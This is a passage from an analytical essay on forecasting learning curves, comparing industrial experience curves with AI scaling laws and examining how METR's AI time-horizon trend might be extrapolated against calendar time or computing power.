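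If the result is 1/3 at β = 1, rare cases can't be the whole explanation, but they might still contribute. When two sources of loss add together, the one that falls more slowly eventually dominates. The experiment should therefore also include a β below 0.5, where the loss from rare cases would fall more slowly than the loss from the other source.

| β | Rare cases only | Softmax only | Both, with enough data |
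|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Liu and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*. They trained a single-layer network with 32 inputs and 128 possible outputs, gave the inputs a power-law spectrum, and varied its exponent from 0 to 2, where 2 corresponds to β = 1. With softmax, the loss always settled on the 1/3 law. When they removed softmax and trained the network on its raw scores, the curve depended on the data. Equal inputs gave an exponential curve, and a spectrum exponent of 2 gave a loss exponent close to 1/2, as the data theory predicts.

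This result separates the two theories more clearly than any other so far, because the same data produced different exponents with and without softmax. But it concerns a spectrum, whereas Hutter's theory is about how often separate cases occur. The network was also tiny, its 32 inputs allowed only a short power law, and its targets were extremely peaked. A language model has many layers that could respond to the data in other ways.

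Barkeshli and colleagues could run a larger test by adjusting the power-law distribution from which they draw the probabilities of each step in a random walk. They have tried two settings, neither of which puts a power law into the data, and left the rest of the range for later work.

### What a shared exponent means in physics

A shared exponent is good evidence of shared structure in one field, the physics of critical points. As water under high pressure approaches its critical temperature of 374°C, the difference in density between its liquid and vapour shrinks to zero as a power of the remaining temperature difference, with an exponent of about 0.33. Certain magnets lose their magnetism with the same exponent as they approach their own critical temperatures, although the forces between their atoms are nothing like those between water molecules. Physicists call this universality, and they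 group systems with the same exponents into universality classes.

Physicists can draw conclusions from a shared exponent because they have a theory of which details don't matter. Close to the critical temperature, particles influence one another across regions far larger than a single molecule. Physicists can average over larger and larger blocks, and the calculation shows that most details of the forces don't affect the exponents, which depend instead on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that vanishes. Physicists can therefore predict which systems will share exponents before anyone measures them. Each group of such systems shares several exponents, so a match on one can be checked against the others.

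Even then, the systems share only these general features. Water and magnets work differently, and researchers have to measure their critical temperatures separately.

Researchers have also proposed universality classes for AI models, but they disagree about which details leave the exponents unchanged. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the text sets the exponents, which many deep networks therefore share, and that a network's design affects only the coefficients. Liu and Gore suggest the reverse, that the network sets the exponents and the coefficients depend on the text. They propose a compromise in which one theory applies early in training and the other late, so both classes would exist but each would cover only part of training.

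Liu and Gore's proposal comes closer to the standard in physics. It gives separate exponents for training time, width and depth, and the attention study adds a prediction about growth inside the model. But the measurements are much less precise than in physics, and Liu and Gore call universality a hypothesis that needs more verification. Universality is a reasonable working assumption for language models of similar design, but not after a design change that affects softmax.

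Nothing comparable connects AI with industry. Novikov's model comes closest because it reduces a learner to the situations it has mastered, but no theory shows that the remaining differences between a factory and a neural network cancel out. Without such a theory, a matching exponent may be a coincidence. For example, the exponent of 0.33 for water is very close to the 0.32 in Wright's law, but that doesn't justify using the behaviour of steam to forecast the cost of aircraft.

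### Running the same tests on an industry

If a factory keeps good records, an engineer can predict its exponent from separate measurements. If rare problems explain Wright's exponent of 0.32, then β must be about 0.47. The tenth most common problem should then occur about 1/30 as often as the most common one, and the hundredth about 1/870 as often. The engineer could check this against a log of faults. If the tenth problem were only 1/100 as common, β would be 1, and labour hours above their floor should fall by 29% with each doubling of output instead of 20%.

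Fixing a fault often stops it from happening again, so a fault log from a mature factory would make the common faults look rarer than they originally were. A log from the first months of production, or from a new factory making a similar product, would give a better estimate of the original frequencies.

A similar check works for groups of people. If differences among learners cause the power law, the spread of individual learning rates should predict the group's exponent. Novikov cites studies that found gamma-distributed rates in large cognitive training datasets and in workers' times on assembly tasks. Researchers could estimate that distribution's shape from some learners and use it to predict the average curve of the others.

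Changing the supposed cause of a factory's savings is much harder. Wartime demand came closest to an experiment, but it changed how much factories produced and did not show why costs fell. A company can still experiment on a smaller scale by varying how it trains its staff.

Novikov works out what the rare-situation model predicts for such an experiment. Suppose a machine has four kinds of fault, which account for 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of breakdowns, and a trainee can repair any kind after seeing it once. The trainer can show each kind as often as it occurs in practice or show all four equally often.

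| Examples shown | Breakdowns the trainee can repair, realistic mix | Breakdowns the trainee can repair, equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.5% | 43.8% |
| 20 | 97.6% | 99.7% |

In the simple model, the realistic mix is better for a short course and the equal mix for a long one. A company could test for this reversal by assigning trainees to the two courses at random. If it didn't appear, the model would be wrong for those workers, perhaps because repairing one kind of fault taught them something about the others, which the model leaves out. A reversal would support the model but not confirm it, since trainees who need to see each fault several times could show the same pattern.

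Examining the parts that make up the total is the most practical test for an industry as a whole. The breakdown of solar costs tracked separate variables, such as silicon use and plant size, instead of only the total. A similar study of a factory could track hours by task, along with scrap, design changes and new equipment. If rare problems cause the learning curve, the time lost to common problems should disappear early, and later savings should come from problems that seldom arise. If practice at routine work is the cause, workers should keep getting faster at routine tasks. The records have to separate the hours spent on routine work from those lost to common and rare problems, because total hours for each aircraft would only reproduce the learning curve.

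## Deciding how much to carry over, and with what margin of error

Tests like these rarely give a clean yes or no. A forecaster may find that two curves have the same shape and part of a mechanism in common, but that different things set their exponents. What carries over depends on what the forecaster has established:

| Finding | What carries over | What must come from the new field |
|---|---|---|
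| The curves have the same shape | An equation to try first | All its constants, and evidence that it beats rival equations |
| They share a mechanism | Expectations about what will bend the curve | The exponent, the floor and the timing of any bend |
| The same thing sets the exponent in both, and has the same value | The exponent | The starting level, the floor and the growth of the driver |
| They have a common cause | A link between the two forecasts, which must speed up or slow down together | How strongly the new curve responds to that cause |

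For aircraft and language models, the evidence supports the first row and perhaps part of the second. A power law with a floor is a sensible equation to try for both. If rare cases slow both kinds of learning, a change in the mix of cases, such as a new aircraft design or a new source of text, should bend either curve. The third row would require something like universality in physics, which nobody has shown for AI and industry.

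### An exponent taken from research payrolls

People do carry exponents into AI from elsewhere. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, modelled the output of AI research as

Y = A·K^0.2·L^0.8

where K is the available computing power, L is the number of computer scientists, and A sets the overall level. The 0.2 came from American economic statistics. Pay makes up about 80% of the value added by research and development firms, and standard economic theory assigns the remaining 20% to capital, which here means computers. With this exponent, each doubling of computing power raises output by 15%. If computing power doubles every two years and the number of researchers stays the same, output doubles in ten years, which is about how fast AI papers and patents have grown.

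Douglas and Verstyuk then compared their 0.2 with scaling-law exponents of 0.05 to 0.15. They gave good reasons why the numbers needn't agree. For example, a scaling law describes one kind of model on one task, while their equation covers the whole field. Even so, they counted the similarity as further evidence for their model.

The similarity between the two exponents is weak evidence of a shared cause, because the share of income that goes to wages has no known connection with the statistics of text or the behaviour of softmax. The exponents aren't very close either. If computing power grows a thousandfold, an exponent of 0.2 gives a fourfold improvement and an exponent of 0.1 only a twofold one.

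Their index of AI benchmark results also doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than papers and patents. They suggest that AI's share of all computing power has grown. If the computing power used for AI doubled every six months, an exponent of 0.2 would give a doubling of output every 2.5 years. But they had no direct measure of that share, so the benchmarks don't firmly test the exponent.

### Marking where two fields differ

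*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) offers a more careful way to decide what carries over. It defines a causal effect as transportable if researchers can work out its size in a new population from experiments done elsewhere and observational data from the new population.

Suppose that a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures how well a treatment works in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall result from Los Angeles would be wrong for New York. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can recompute it:

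effect in New York = sum over all ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

They need New York's age distribution, but not a second trial.

The diagram for this example has three circles, labelled age, treatment and outcome. Arrows run from age to both treatment and outcome, and from treatment to outcome. A square marks each place where the cities may differ, and here the only square points to age. No square points to the outcome because we assume that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. If squares pointed to all three circles, the Los Angeles trial would be of no use in New York.

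The calculation can fail if researchers use a substitute for age, such as language skills. A New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skills may differ in age, and age is what affects the response. The recorded data could look the same in either case, so researchers have to know why the cities differ before choosing a formula.

A forecaster can use the same method for factories, carrying over the learning rate for each kind of job and measuring the mix of jobs in the new factory. Suppose each doubling of output cuts the hours for routine jobs by 10% and for difficult jobs by 30%. In an old factory that divides its hours equally between them, total hours fall by 20%. A new factory spends 80% of its hours on routine jobs. If its workers learn each kind of job at the same rate as in the old factory, the first doubling will cut its hours by 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%.

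For a language model, the square that marks a difference between the fields in the causal diagram would have to point to the loss itself, because the model may respond to experience differently from a factory. The model starts each training run from scratch, and softmax may set the exponent of its learning curve. Reweighting the aircraft data can't correct for that difference, so the exponent has to be estimated from training runs.

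Pearl and Bareinboim concede that their method requires enough background knowledge to say where two populations may differ. They also say that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A forecaster who draws the diagram has to state the assumptions, so others can challenge them.

### Combining a field's own record with a reference class

A new field's record is often too short to estimate its exponent precisely. Partial pooling combines the field's own estimate with the average for a reference class of similar fields, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

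Suppose that a new product's exponent is 0.40, with a standard error of 0.10. Exponents in the reference class average 0.30 and have a standard deviation of 0.15. Each number gets a weight of one over its squared uncertainty:

(0.40/0.10² + 0.30/0.15²) / (1/0.10² + 1/0.15²) = (40 + 13.3) / (100 + 44.4) = 0.37

The standard error falls from 0.10 to 1/√144.4, or 0.083. How far the estimate moves depends on how good the field's own data are:

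| Standard error of the field's own estimate | Weight on its own estimate | Combined exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 96% | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 69% | 0.37 |
| 0.30 | 20% | 0.32 |

Pooling makes a model fit each group's existing data slightly worse but generally improves its predictions of new data (*An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference*, 2018).

The result also depends on the choice of class. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a review in which most products had exponents between about 0.07 and 0.7, while minerals and fossil fuels mostly have exponents near zero. The median exponent is about 0.6 in the data that Lafond and colleagues collected on 51 technologies. Using 0.6 as the class average, with the same spread, would raise the combined exponent in the example from 0.37 to 0.46.

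Some of the exponents in that data set are too high to be plausible effects of experience. Milk's exponent of 2.6 would mean an 83% cut in cost with each doubling of production. Milk production grew by less than 1% a year, and by Sahal's identity even a slow fall in cost gives a huge exponent when output hardly grows. A class average can therefore mix up the effects of experience and time, just as a single curve can.

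### When a new field doesn't belong to the class

Partial pooling assumes that the new field is exchangeable with the members of the class. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) gives the example of hospitals, which are exchangeable if knowing their names doesn't help a statistician predict which will have better results. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) argues that pooling is justified only by a real structure of this kind, such as a set of schools or hospitals.

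A product's name often carries information about its exponent. For coal, a forecaster should expect an exponent near zero, whatever the average for manufactured goods. One remedy, which *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes for medical studies, is to sort the groups into clusters and pool only within each cluster. A forecaster could then pool coal with copper, and aircraft with ships.

A missing shared cause undermines exchangeability. Suppose that the factories' exponents cluster around 0.30 because rare assembly faults slow them all down. If something else sets the exponent for language models, the factories' average gives no information about it. Suppose also that a few early training runs give the correct exponent for computing power, 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Pooling with the factories would raise the estimate to 0.075. After a thousandfold increase in computing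 power, the pooled forecast would put the loss at 60% of its present level instead of the correct 71%. The calculated standard error would still fall slightly, from 0.050 to 0.047, making the worse forecast look more certain.

Exponents from other language models would make a better reference class than the aircraft exponent, if their designers used similar networks and measured loss in the same way. The forecaster could then leave the aircraft exponent out of the calculation and use the aircraft record only for ideas about what might bend the curve.

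A common cause also makes errors in separate forecasts coincide. Way and colleagues assume for simplicity that the technologies in their investment model are uncorrelated, but acknowledge that real projects can be correlated and benefit from one another. Suppose there is a 20% chance that chips stop getting cheaper in the next five years. Someone who forecasts consumer electronics and AI training separately might put the chance that both lose this saving at 20% × 20%, or 4%. The right answer is 20%, since both use chips. It is safer to forecast the price of chips once and use each possible outcome in both forecasts.

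### Testing forecasts on 51 technologies

Lafond and colleagues measured how far such forecasts tend to miss by running hindcasts on their 51 technologies, including chemicals, energy technologies, computer hardware, consumer goods and food. They used the five yearly changes in six consecutive years of data to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. Then they moved the starting point forward by a year and repeated this until the data ran out.

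The test covered both Wright's law and Moore's law. The Wright's law forecasts used actual future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Despite this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. The difference was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

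The two laws forecast about equally well because production in most of these industries grew roughly exponentially, so experience, measured as cumulative production, also grew at a nearly steady rate. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula showing that if production grows by about 10% a year, yearly fluctuations in the growth of cumulative production are about 22% as large as those in the growth of annual production. For solar modules, both laws implied that costs would fall by about 11% a year if past growth continued.

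### How the margin of error grows

The hindcasts also test a formula for the size of the errors. In the time-trend model, the logarithm of cost changes every year by a constant amount plus a random shock with variance σ². The forecaster estimates the constant by averaging the last m yearly changes, and then extends it τ years ahead. There are two sources of error:

- Future shocks accumulate. After τ years, their total has a variance of τσ².
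- The estimated trend is slightly wrong. An average of m changes has a variance of σ²/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies the error by τ, so the variance becomes τ²σ²/m.

The expected squared error is therefore

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With m = 5, the expected squared error is σ²(5 + 25/5) = 10σ² for a forecast five years ahead and σ²(10 + 100/5) = 30σ² for one ten years ahead. Doubling the horizon from five to ten years triples the expected squared error, and uncertainty about the trend accounts for two-thirds of the ten-year total.

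The next table converts these errors into ranges for a technology with σ = 0.10 (shocks of roughly 10% a year). A factor of 2 means the actual cost should fall between half and twice the forecast 95% of the time.

| Years ahead | Factor with 5 past changes | Factor with 40 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 7.1 | 2.9 |

These ranges assume the forecaster knows σ. Farmer and Lafond showed that when the forecaster must also estimate σ from the same m changes, the expected squared error, measured against the estimated variance, is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). With five changes this factor is 2, so the 10 and 30 become 20 and 60. Shocks also tend to carry over partly from one year to the next. For long records and horizons, the average carry-over that Lafond and colleagues used adds about another 37%.

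Forecasts from Wright's law are less accurate if experience starts growing faster. Suppose experience has grown steadily for five years and then starts growing twice as fast. Any error in the exponent now applies to twice as much growth, and because the error is squared, the second term in the formula is multiplied by four. Five years ahead, the expected squared error is σ²(5 + 4 × 5), or 25σ² instead of 10σ². This matters for a government that plans to subsidise production, since its forecast depends on an exponent measured during slower growth.

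### Forecasting without knowing the cause

Successful hindcasts don't show why costs fell, since two laws with different drivers predicted past costs about equally well. Lafond and colleagues say their errors are compatible with a true experience curve, but that they didn't check whether a spurious one could produce the same errors.

A forecaster can use a trend without knowing its cause as long as conditions stay much the same. Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 technologies without considering what was happening in each industry. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. They used the errors across all the technologies to calculate that solar modules had about a 5% chance of costing as much in 2030 as in 2013.

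The way they chose the technologies probably makes such margins too narrow for a new field. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster at the start of those records couldn't have known which ones to drop. Lafond and colleagues, who took most of their 51 technologies from this group, also warn that their data came from published experience curves, which aren't a representative sample of products.

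### How accurate AI forecasts have been

The record for AI is much shorter and depends on who made the forecasts, and when. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI experts predicted the dates of 32 milestones, and judged that they got the overall pace about right. More recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

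Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* assesses shorter forecasts more favourably. The table compares some of its results with some of Todd's. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (median, Epoch AI) | 40% | 40.7% |
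| OSWorld, end of 2025 (median, Epoch AI) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, and most correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

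Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. This was much like partial pooling, and it failed because the older trend no longer described the field. He also underestimated how fast scores rise when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, the next step of the same size takes it to 8%, not 6%.

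Forecasters have also been too sure of themselves. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about how well AI would do in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall inside more than half of them. He found the same overconfidence on every question.

This record can't show whether forecasts based on historical analogy do better or worse than others, because Todd groups forecasts by who made them. A superforecaster may have used the history of computer chips, a recent benchmark trend or a guess. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has the same limitation. It compares superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions about AI and other global risks, and finds them about equally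 accurate overall.

To test analogies directly, forecasters would have to publish two forecasts for each question before the answer is known, one using only AI data and the other also using data from an older technology. Scoring both would show whether the older data improved the forecast and whether the stated margins of error were wide enough. A few dozen questions might not be enough, because a single change in the pace of AI could affect most of the answers.

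## A full check: does AI's time horizon behave like Moore's law?

The time horizon of AI agents has been doubling since 2019, and many forecasters extend the trend by date, as engineers did with Moore's law. That is enough if horizons behave like chips. But if they depend on how much computing power developers use, the forecast has to start from developers' budgets, and its dates can differ by several years from those of a forecast based on date alone.

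### METR's measure and its latest values

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

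1. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages their successful times. For the other tasks it relies on estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes a human expert with little or no background in the project. It doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

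METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run rate stayed the same, but recent growth looked faster:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
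|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row uses the old estimates for models from before 2023, because METR didn't retest those models. The differences between the middle columns come mainly from the choice of tasks. On the new set of tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

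The newest horizons are much less certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is one doubling every three months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. A true value of 5 hours would make the doubling time about eight months, and 66 hours would make it about six weeks.

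METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the new tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of them. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts that model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. Evidence about the rest of 2026 comes mostly from other measures.

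### The claim and the shape of the curve

The comparison with Moore's law gives a testable prediction that the 50% horizon on a fixed set of software tasks will keep doubling at equal intervals of calendar time, even if growth in spending on computing power speeds up or slows down moderately. The horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 16 hours for Mythos, which is nearly 11 doublings and slightly more than Moore forecast for chips between 1965 and 1975.

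For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fit the time horizons much better than a straight line on ordinary axes or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a particular date. METR didn't use a curve with a ceiling, because growth hadn't slowed and small changes in the data would have changed the estimated ceiling enormously.

Since then, the doubling time has shortened, which makes a single exponential less convincing. Either the trend broke around 2024 or it has been faster than exponential all along. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* gives two arguments for expecting faster-than-exponential growth at some level of ability. First, an AI that can do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Second, long tasks differ less from one another than short ones do, so going from a one-month task to a two-month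 task may require fewer new skills than going from one minute to two.

These arguments can greatly change a forecast. If each doubling takes 92% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 1/(1 − 0.92), or 12.5, times as long as the first. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* changed this ratio from 0.92 to 1, which gives an ordinary exponential, in a prominent forecasting model. The model's date for superintelligence moved from July 2034 to after 2045.

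However, the argument from infinity is weaker than it looks, because METR's measure of ability can become infinite while the ability itself improves at an ordinary pace.

### A straight line in years or in inputs?

The forecasting model comes from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. They extrapolate METR's trend against effective compute instead of the date. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a method that needs half as many operations for the same result counts as much as twice the chips. They expect the trend in calendar time to bend because growth in chips, money and staff may slow, while AI that helps with AI research may speed progress up.

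One reader commented that this axis is "slightly wrong". The reader agreed that the trend would break if investment stopped or AI massively sped up research. Otherwise, the reader expected a straight line in calendar time to beat a model that adjusts for changes in spending, because that happened with chips. Chip progress fits poorly against the industry's yearly revenue and investment, so a forecaster who relied on them in 1990 would have done badly. It fits cumulative investment much better, and calendar time slightly better still.

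Another reader preferred Wright's law for a new field, citing Nagy and colleagues, who found that it forecast costs slightly better than Moore's law did. Applying Wright's law to AI requires deciding what to count as production. The reader suggested total hours of chip use, or total use of the models adjusted for their quality.

The discussion then turned to the objection that if a massive change in investment would break the straight line, a moderate change ought to bend it. The reply was that some progress has to happen in sequence, so extra money can't speed it up much, and that the forces pushing a trend up and down often roughly cancel. For example, chips get harder to improve, but engineers design them on better computers.

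A third reader thought the comparison mixed up two kinds of question. Chips follow an industrial experience curve, and the AI counterpart would plot cost per token against the number of tokens served. Time horizons belong with scaling laws, which are naturally plotted against the scale of the inputs.

The first reader's conclusion is stronger than the evidence from chips supports. Investment grew fairly steadily for decades, so years and cumulative investment rose together, and a slightly better fit for one is only weak evidence for it over the other. The reader's data also stopped in 2010, about when the original Moore's law ended. The reader expected cumulative investment to fit better than years after that, but only because investment slowed in response to the end of Moore's law. This is a fair warning about reverse causation, and it also means that neither period shows what would have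 happened if investment had slowed for an unrelated reason.

The third reader is right about models trained by one method at different sizes. But METR's chart compares successive models from competing companies that keep changing their methods, so it also partly reflects what organisations have learned, as an aircraft factory's curve does.

One developer of the AI Futures model explained that the team ran it over past years to convert the trend by release date into a trend by effective compute. Nobody measured effective compute independently and then found that horizons followed it, so the model doesn't provide separate evidence for effective compute either.

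Even a forecaster who has identified the right driver of a trend can miss what will keep it going. Another reader pointed out that researchers had demonstrated an early form of extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on today's chips, in 1986. Few people forecasting in 1990 would have guessed how much it would matter. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that AI's long-run trend might, like Moore's law, be a stack of S-curves. He also stresses that AI's steady gains have come from exponential growth in inputs, and that this growth can't continue forever.

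### How a failure rate becomes a time horizon

The dispute would be easier to settle if someone knew why horizons grow. *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?* (Sourbut, 2026) builds an explanation on Ord's earlier finding that a simple model fits METR's data reasonably well. In that model, an agent has the same chance of failing, or hazard rate, at every step of a task, so its success rate halves with each fixed increase in the task's length.

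Sourbut takes the steps to be subtasks. A task that takes people longer usually contains more separate things to get right, so its length in hours is a rough count of them. If P is the hazard rate per subtask, the chance of completing a task with n subtasks is

success = (1 − P)^n

Setting this to one half gives the horizon:

n = ln(0.5)/ln(1 − P), or about 0.69/P

An agent that fails on 2% of subtasks has a horizon of 34 subtasks, and one that fails on 1% has a horizon of 69. Halving the hazard rate doubles the horizon, so if the horizon doubles every seven months, the hazard rate halves every seven months.

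The formula also predicts that the 80% horizon is always about 32% of the 50% horizon, so both should double at the same pace. METR finds very similar trends for the two. This supports the formula only mildly, because many other success curves would also give parallel trends.

METR's results for GPT-5 give more evidence about what the hazard rate stands for. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third and failed in all six on another third. If every attempt had been a coin toss, all six would have ended the same way on only about 3% of tasks. Most failures therefore came from something about the particular task, as they would if Sourbut is right to interpret P as the share of subtasks that the agent doesn't know how to do.

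Why P falls is less clear. Sourbut's best guess is that agents get better at subtasks as they train on more examples of similar ones. If P falls as a power law of the amount of relevant data D, then

horizon ∝ D^a

and if D grows exponentially with time, so does the horizon. Sourbut compares this with the step from Moore's law to Wright's law, because it replaces the date with a driver and makes a forecast possible when the driver's growth changes. For example, if a is 1, a tenfold yearly increase in training inputs doubles the horizon every 3.6 months. A fourfold increase doubles it every six months, and a 1.5-fold increase every 20 months. Sourbut mentions all three growth rates as possible stages, with tenfold growth ending soon, and in May 2026 expected horizons to grow less steeply "quite soon".

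The main weakness of the comparison with Wright's law is that, by Sahal's identity, any quantity that grows exponentially alongside the horizon will have a power-law relationship with it. Sourbut has no measurements of relevant data over time, and admits that the account doesn't easily explain why agents do better when they reason for longer, since that adds no training data.

The proposed mechanism resembles Hutter's memorising learner, whose error falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of β/(1+β), always below 1. If subtasks work the same way with β = 0.5, doubling the horizon takes eight times as much data. Developers could test this by counting how often particular subtasks occur in the training data and checking which ones the agent fails.

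### Horizons in proportion to computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, choose computing power as the driver and work out what follows. Their model has two equations. The first makes the horizon Y depend on training compute C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A·C)

F can be any smooth function. The second, which comes from the economics of research, describes how algorithms improve:

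dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here E is the computing power used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The result takes four steps:

1. Let γ be the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. The first equation then makes the growth rate of Y equal to γ times the sum of the growth rates of C and A.
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This stays constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as E, and it soon settles there when E grows quickly.
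3. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute, which grows at rate g, then

growth rate of Y = γ·(1 + λ/β)·g

4. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so γ must have been constant, which makes F a power law.

Horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so the multiplier is about 0.89. Doubling all research compute would raise the horizon by about 85%. Doubling only the training compute, with the same algorithms, would raise it by 37%.

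The test of whether γ is constant used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Within each family, the developers kept the method much the same and varied the size. If γ is constant, the horizon should follow a straight line against training compute on log-log axes, with the same slope for both families. A single slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation across 30 data points, after allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level.

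The points levelled off at the top, possibly because all the Llama models trained on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues used the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues to find the least compute that would have reached each model's loss. With that adjustment, the shared slope accounted for 94.9%.

This is better evidence than two trends rising together, because model size changed while the method stayed nearly fixed. It is still thin, because it comes from only two model families. The team inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does. The test also covers only the direct effect of training compute. With λ/β at 0.95, about half of the predicted growth comes through research, and no experiment tests that half.

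The forecast combines the model with OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Simple extrapolation predicts that AI will complete one-month tasks at 50% success in 2029, and the model delays that date to 2033. At 80% success, the delay for the same tasks is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they need happen after compute growth slows. The delays are also longer if γ declines as compute grows, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better. One-week tasks at 50% success would then be delayed by seven years instead of two.

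The most important assumption is that computing power is the only bottleneck on research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more chips. When they added human researchers to the equation, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6-fold a year, and AI systems that do research could add labour much faster.

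A forecaster can't test this assumption with the historical data, because OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both rose along nearly straight lines between 2018 and 2025. Testing it would require a period in which compute didn't rise steadily with time.

### Looking for a break between compute and time

Chip sales seem to offer a test. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Its doubling time therefore rose from under five months to nine. If horizons grew in proportion to chip sales, the doubling time for horizons should have roughly doubled too. Instead it shortened, to 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

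That would be strong evidence against compute as the driver if chip sales were the same as training compute. They differ partly because developers train on all the chips they have, including those from earlier years, but this matters little. If sales grew sixfold a year and then slowed to 2.5-fold, the total stock of chips would grow about 3.1-fold in the first year after the change and 2.7-fold in the second.

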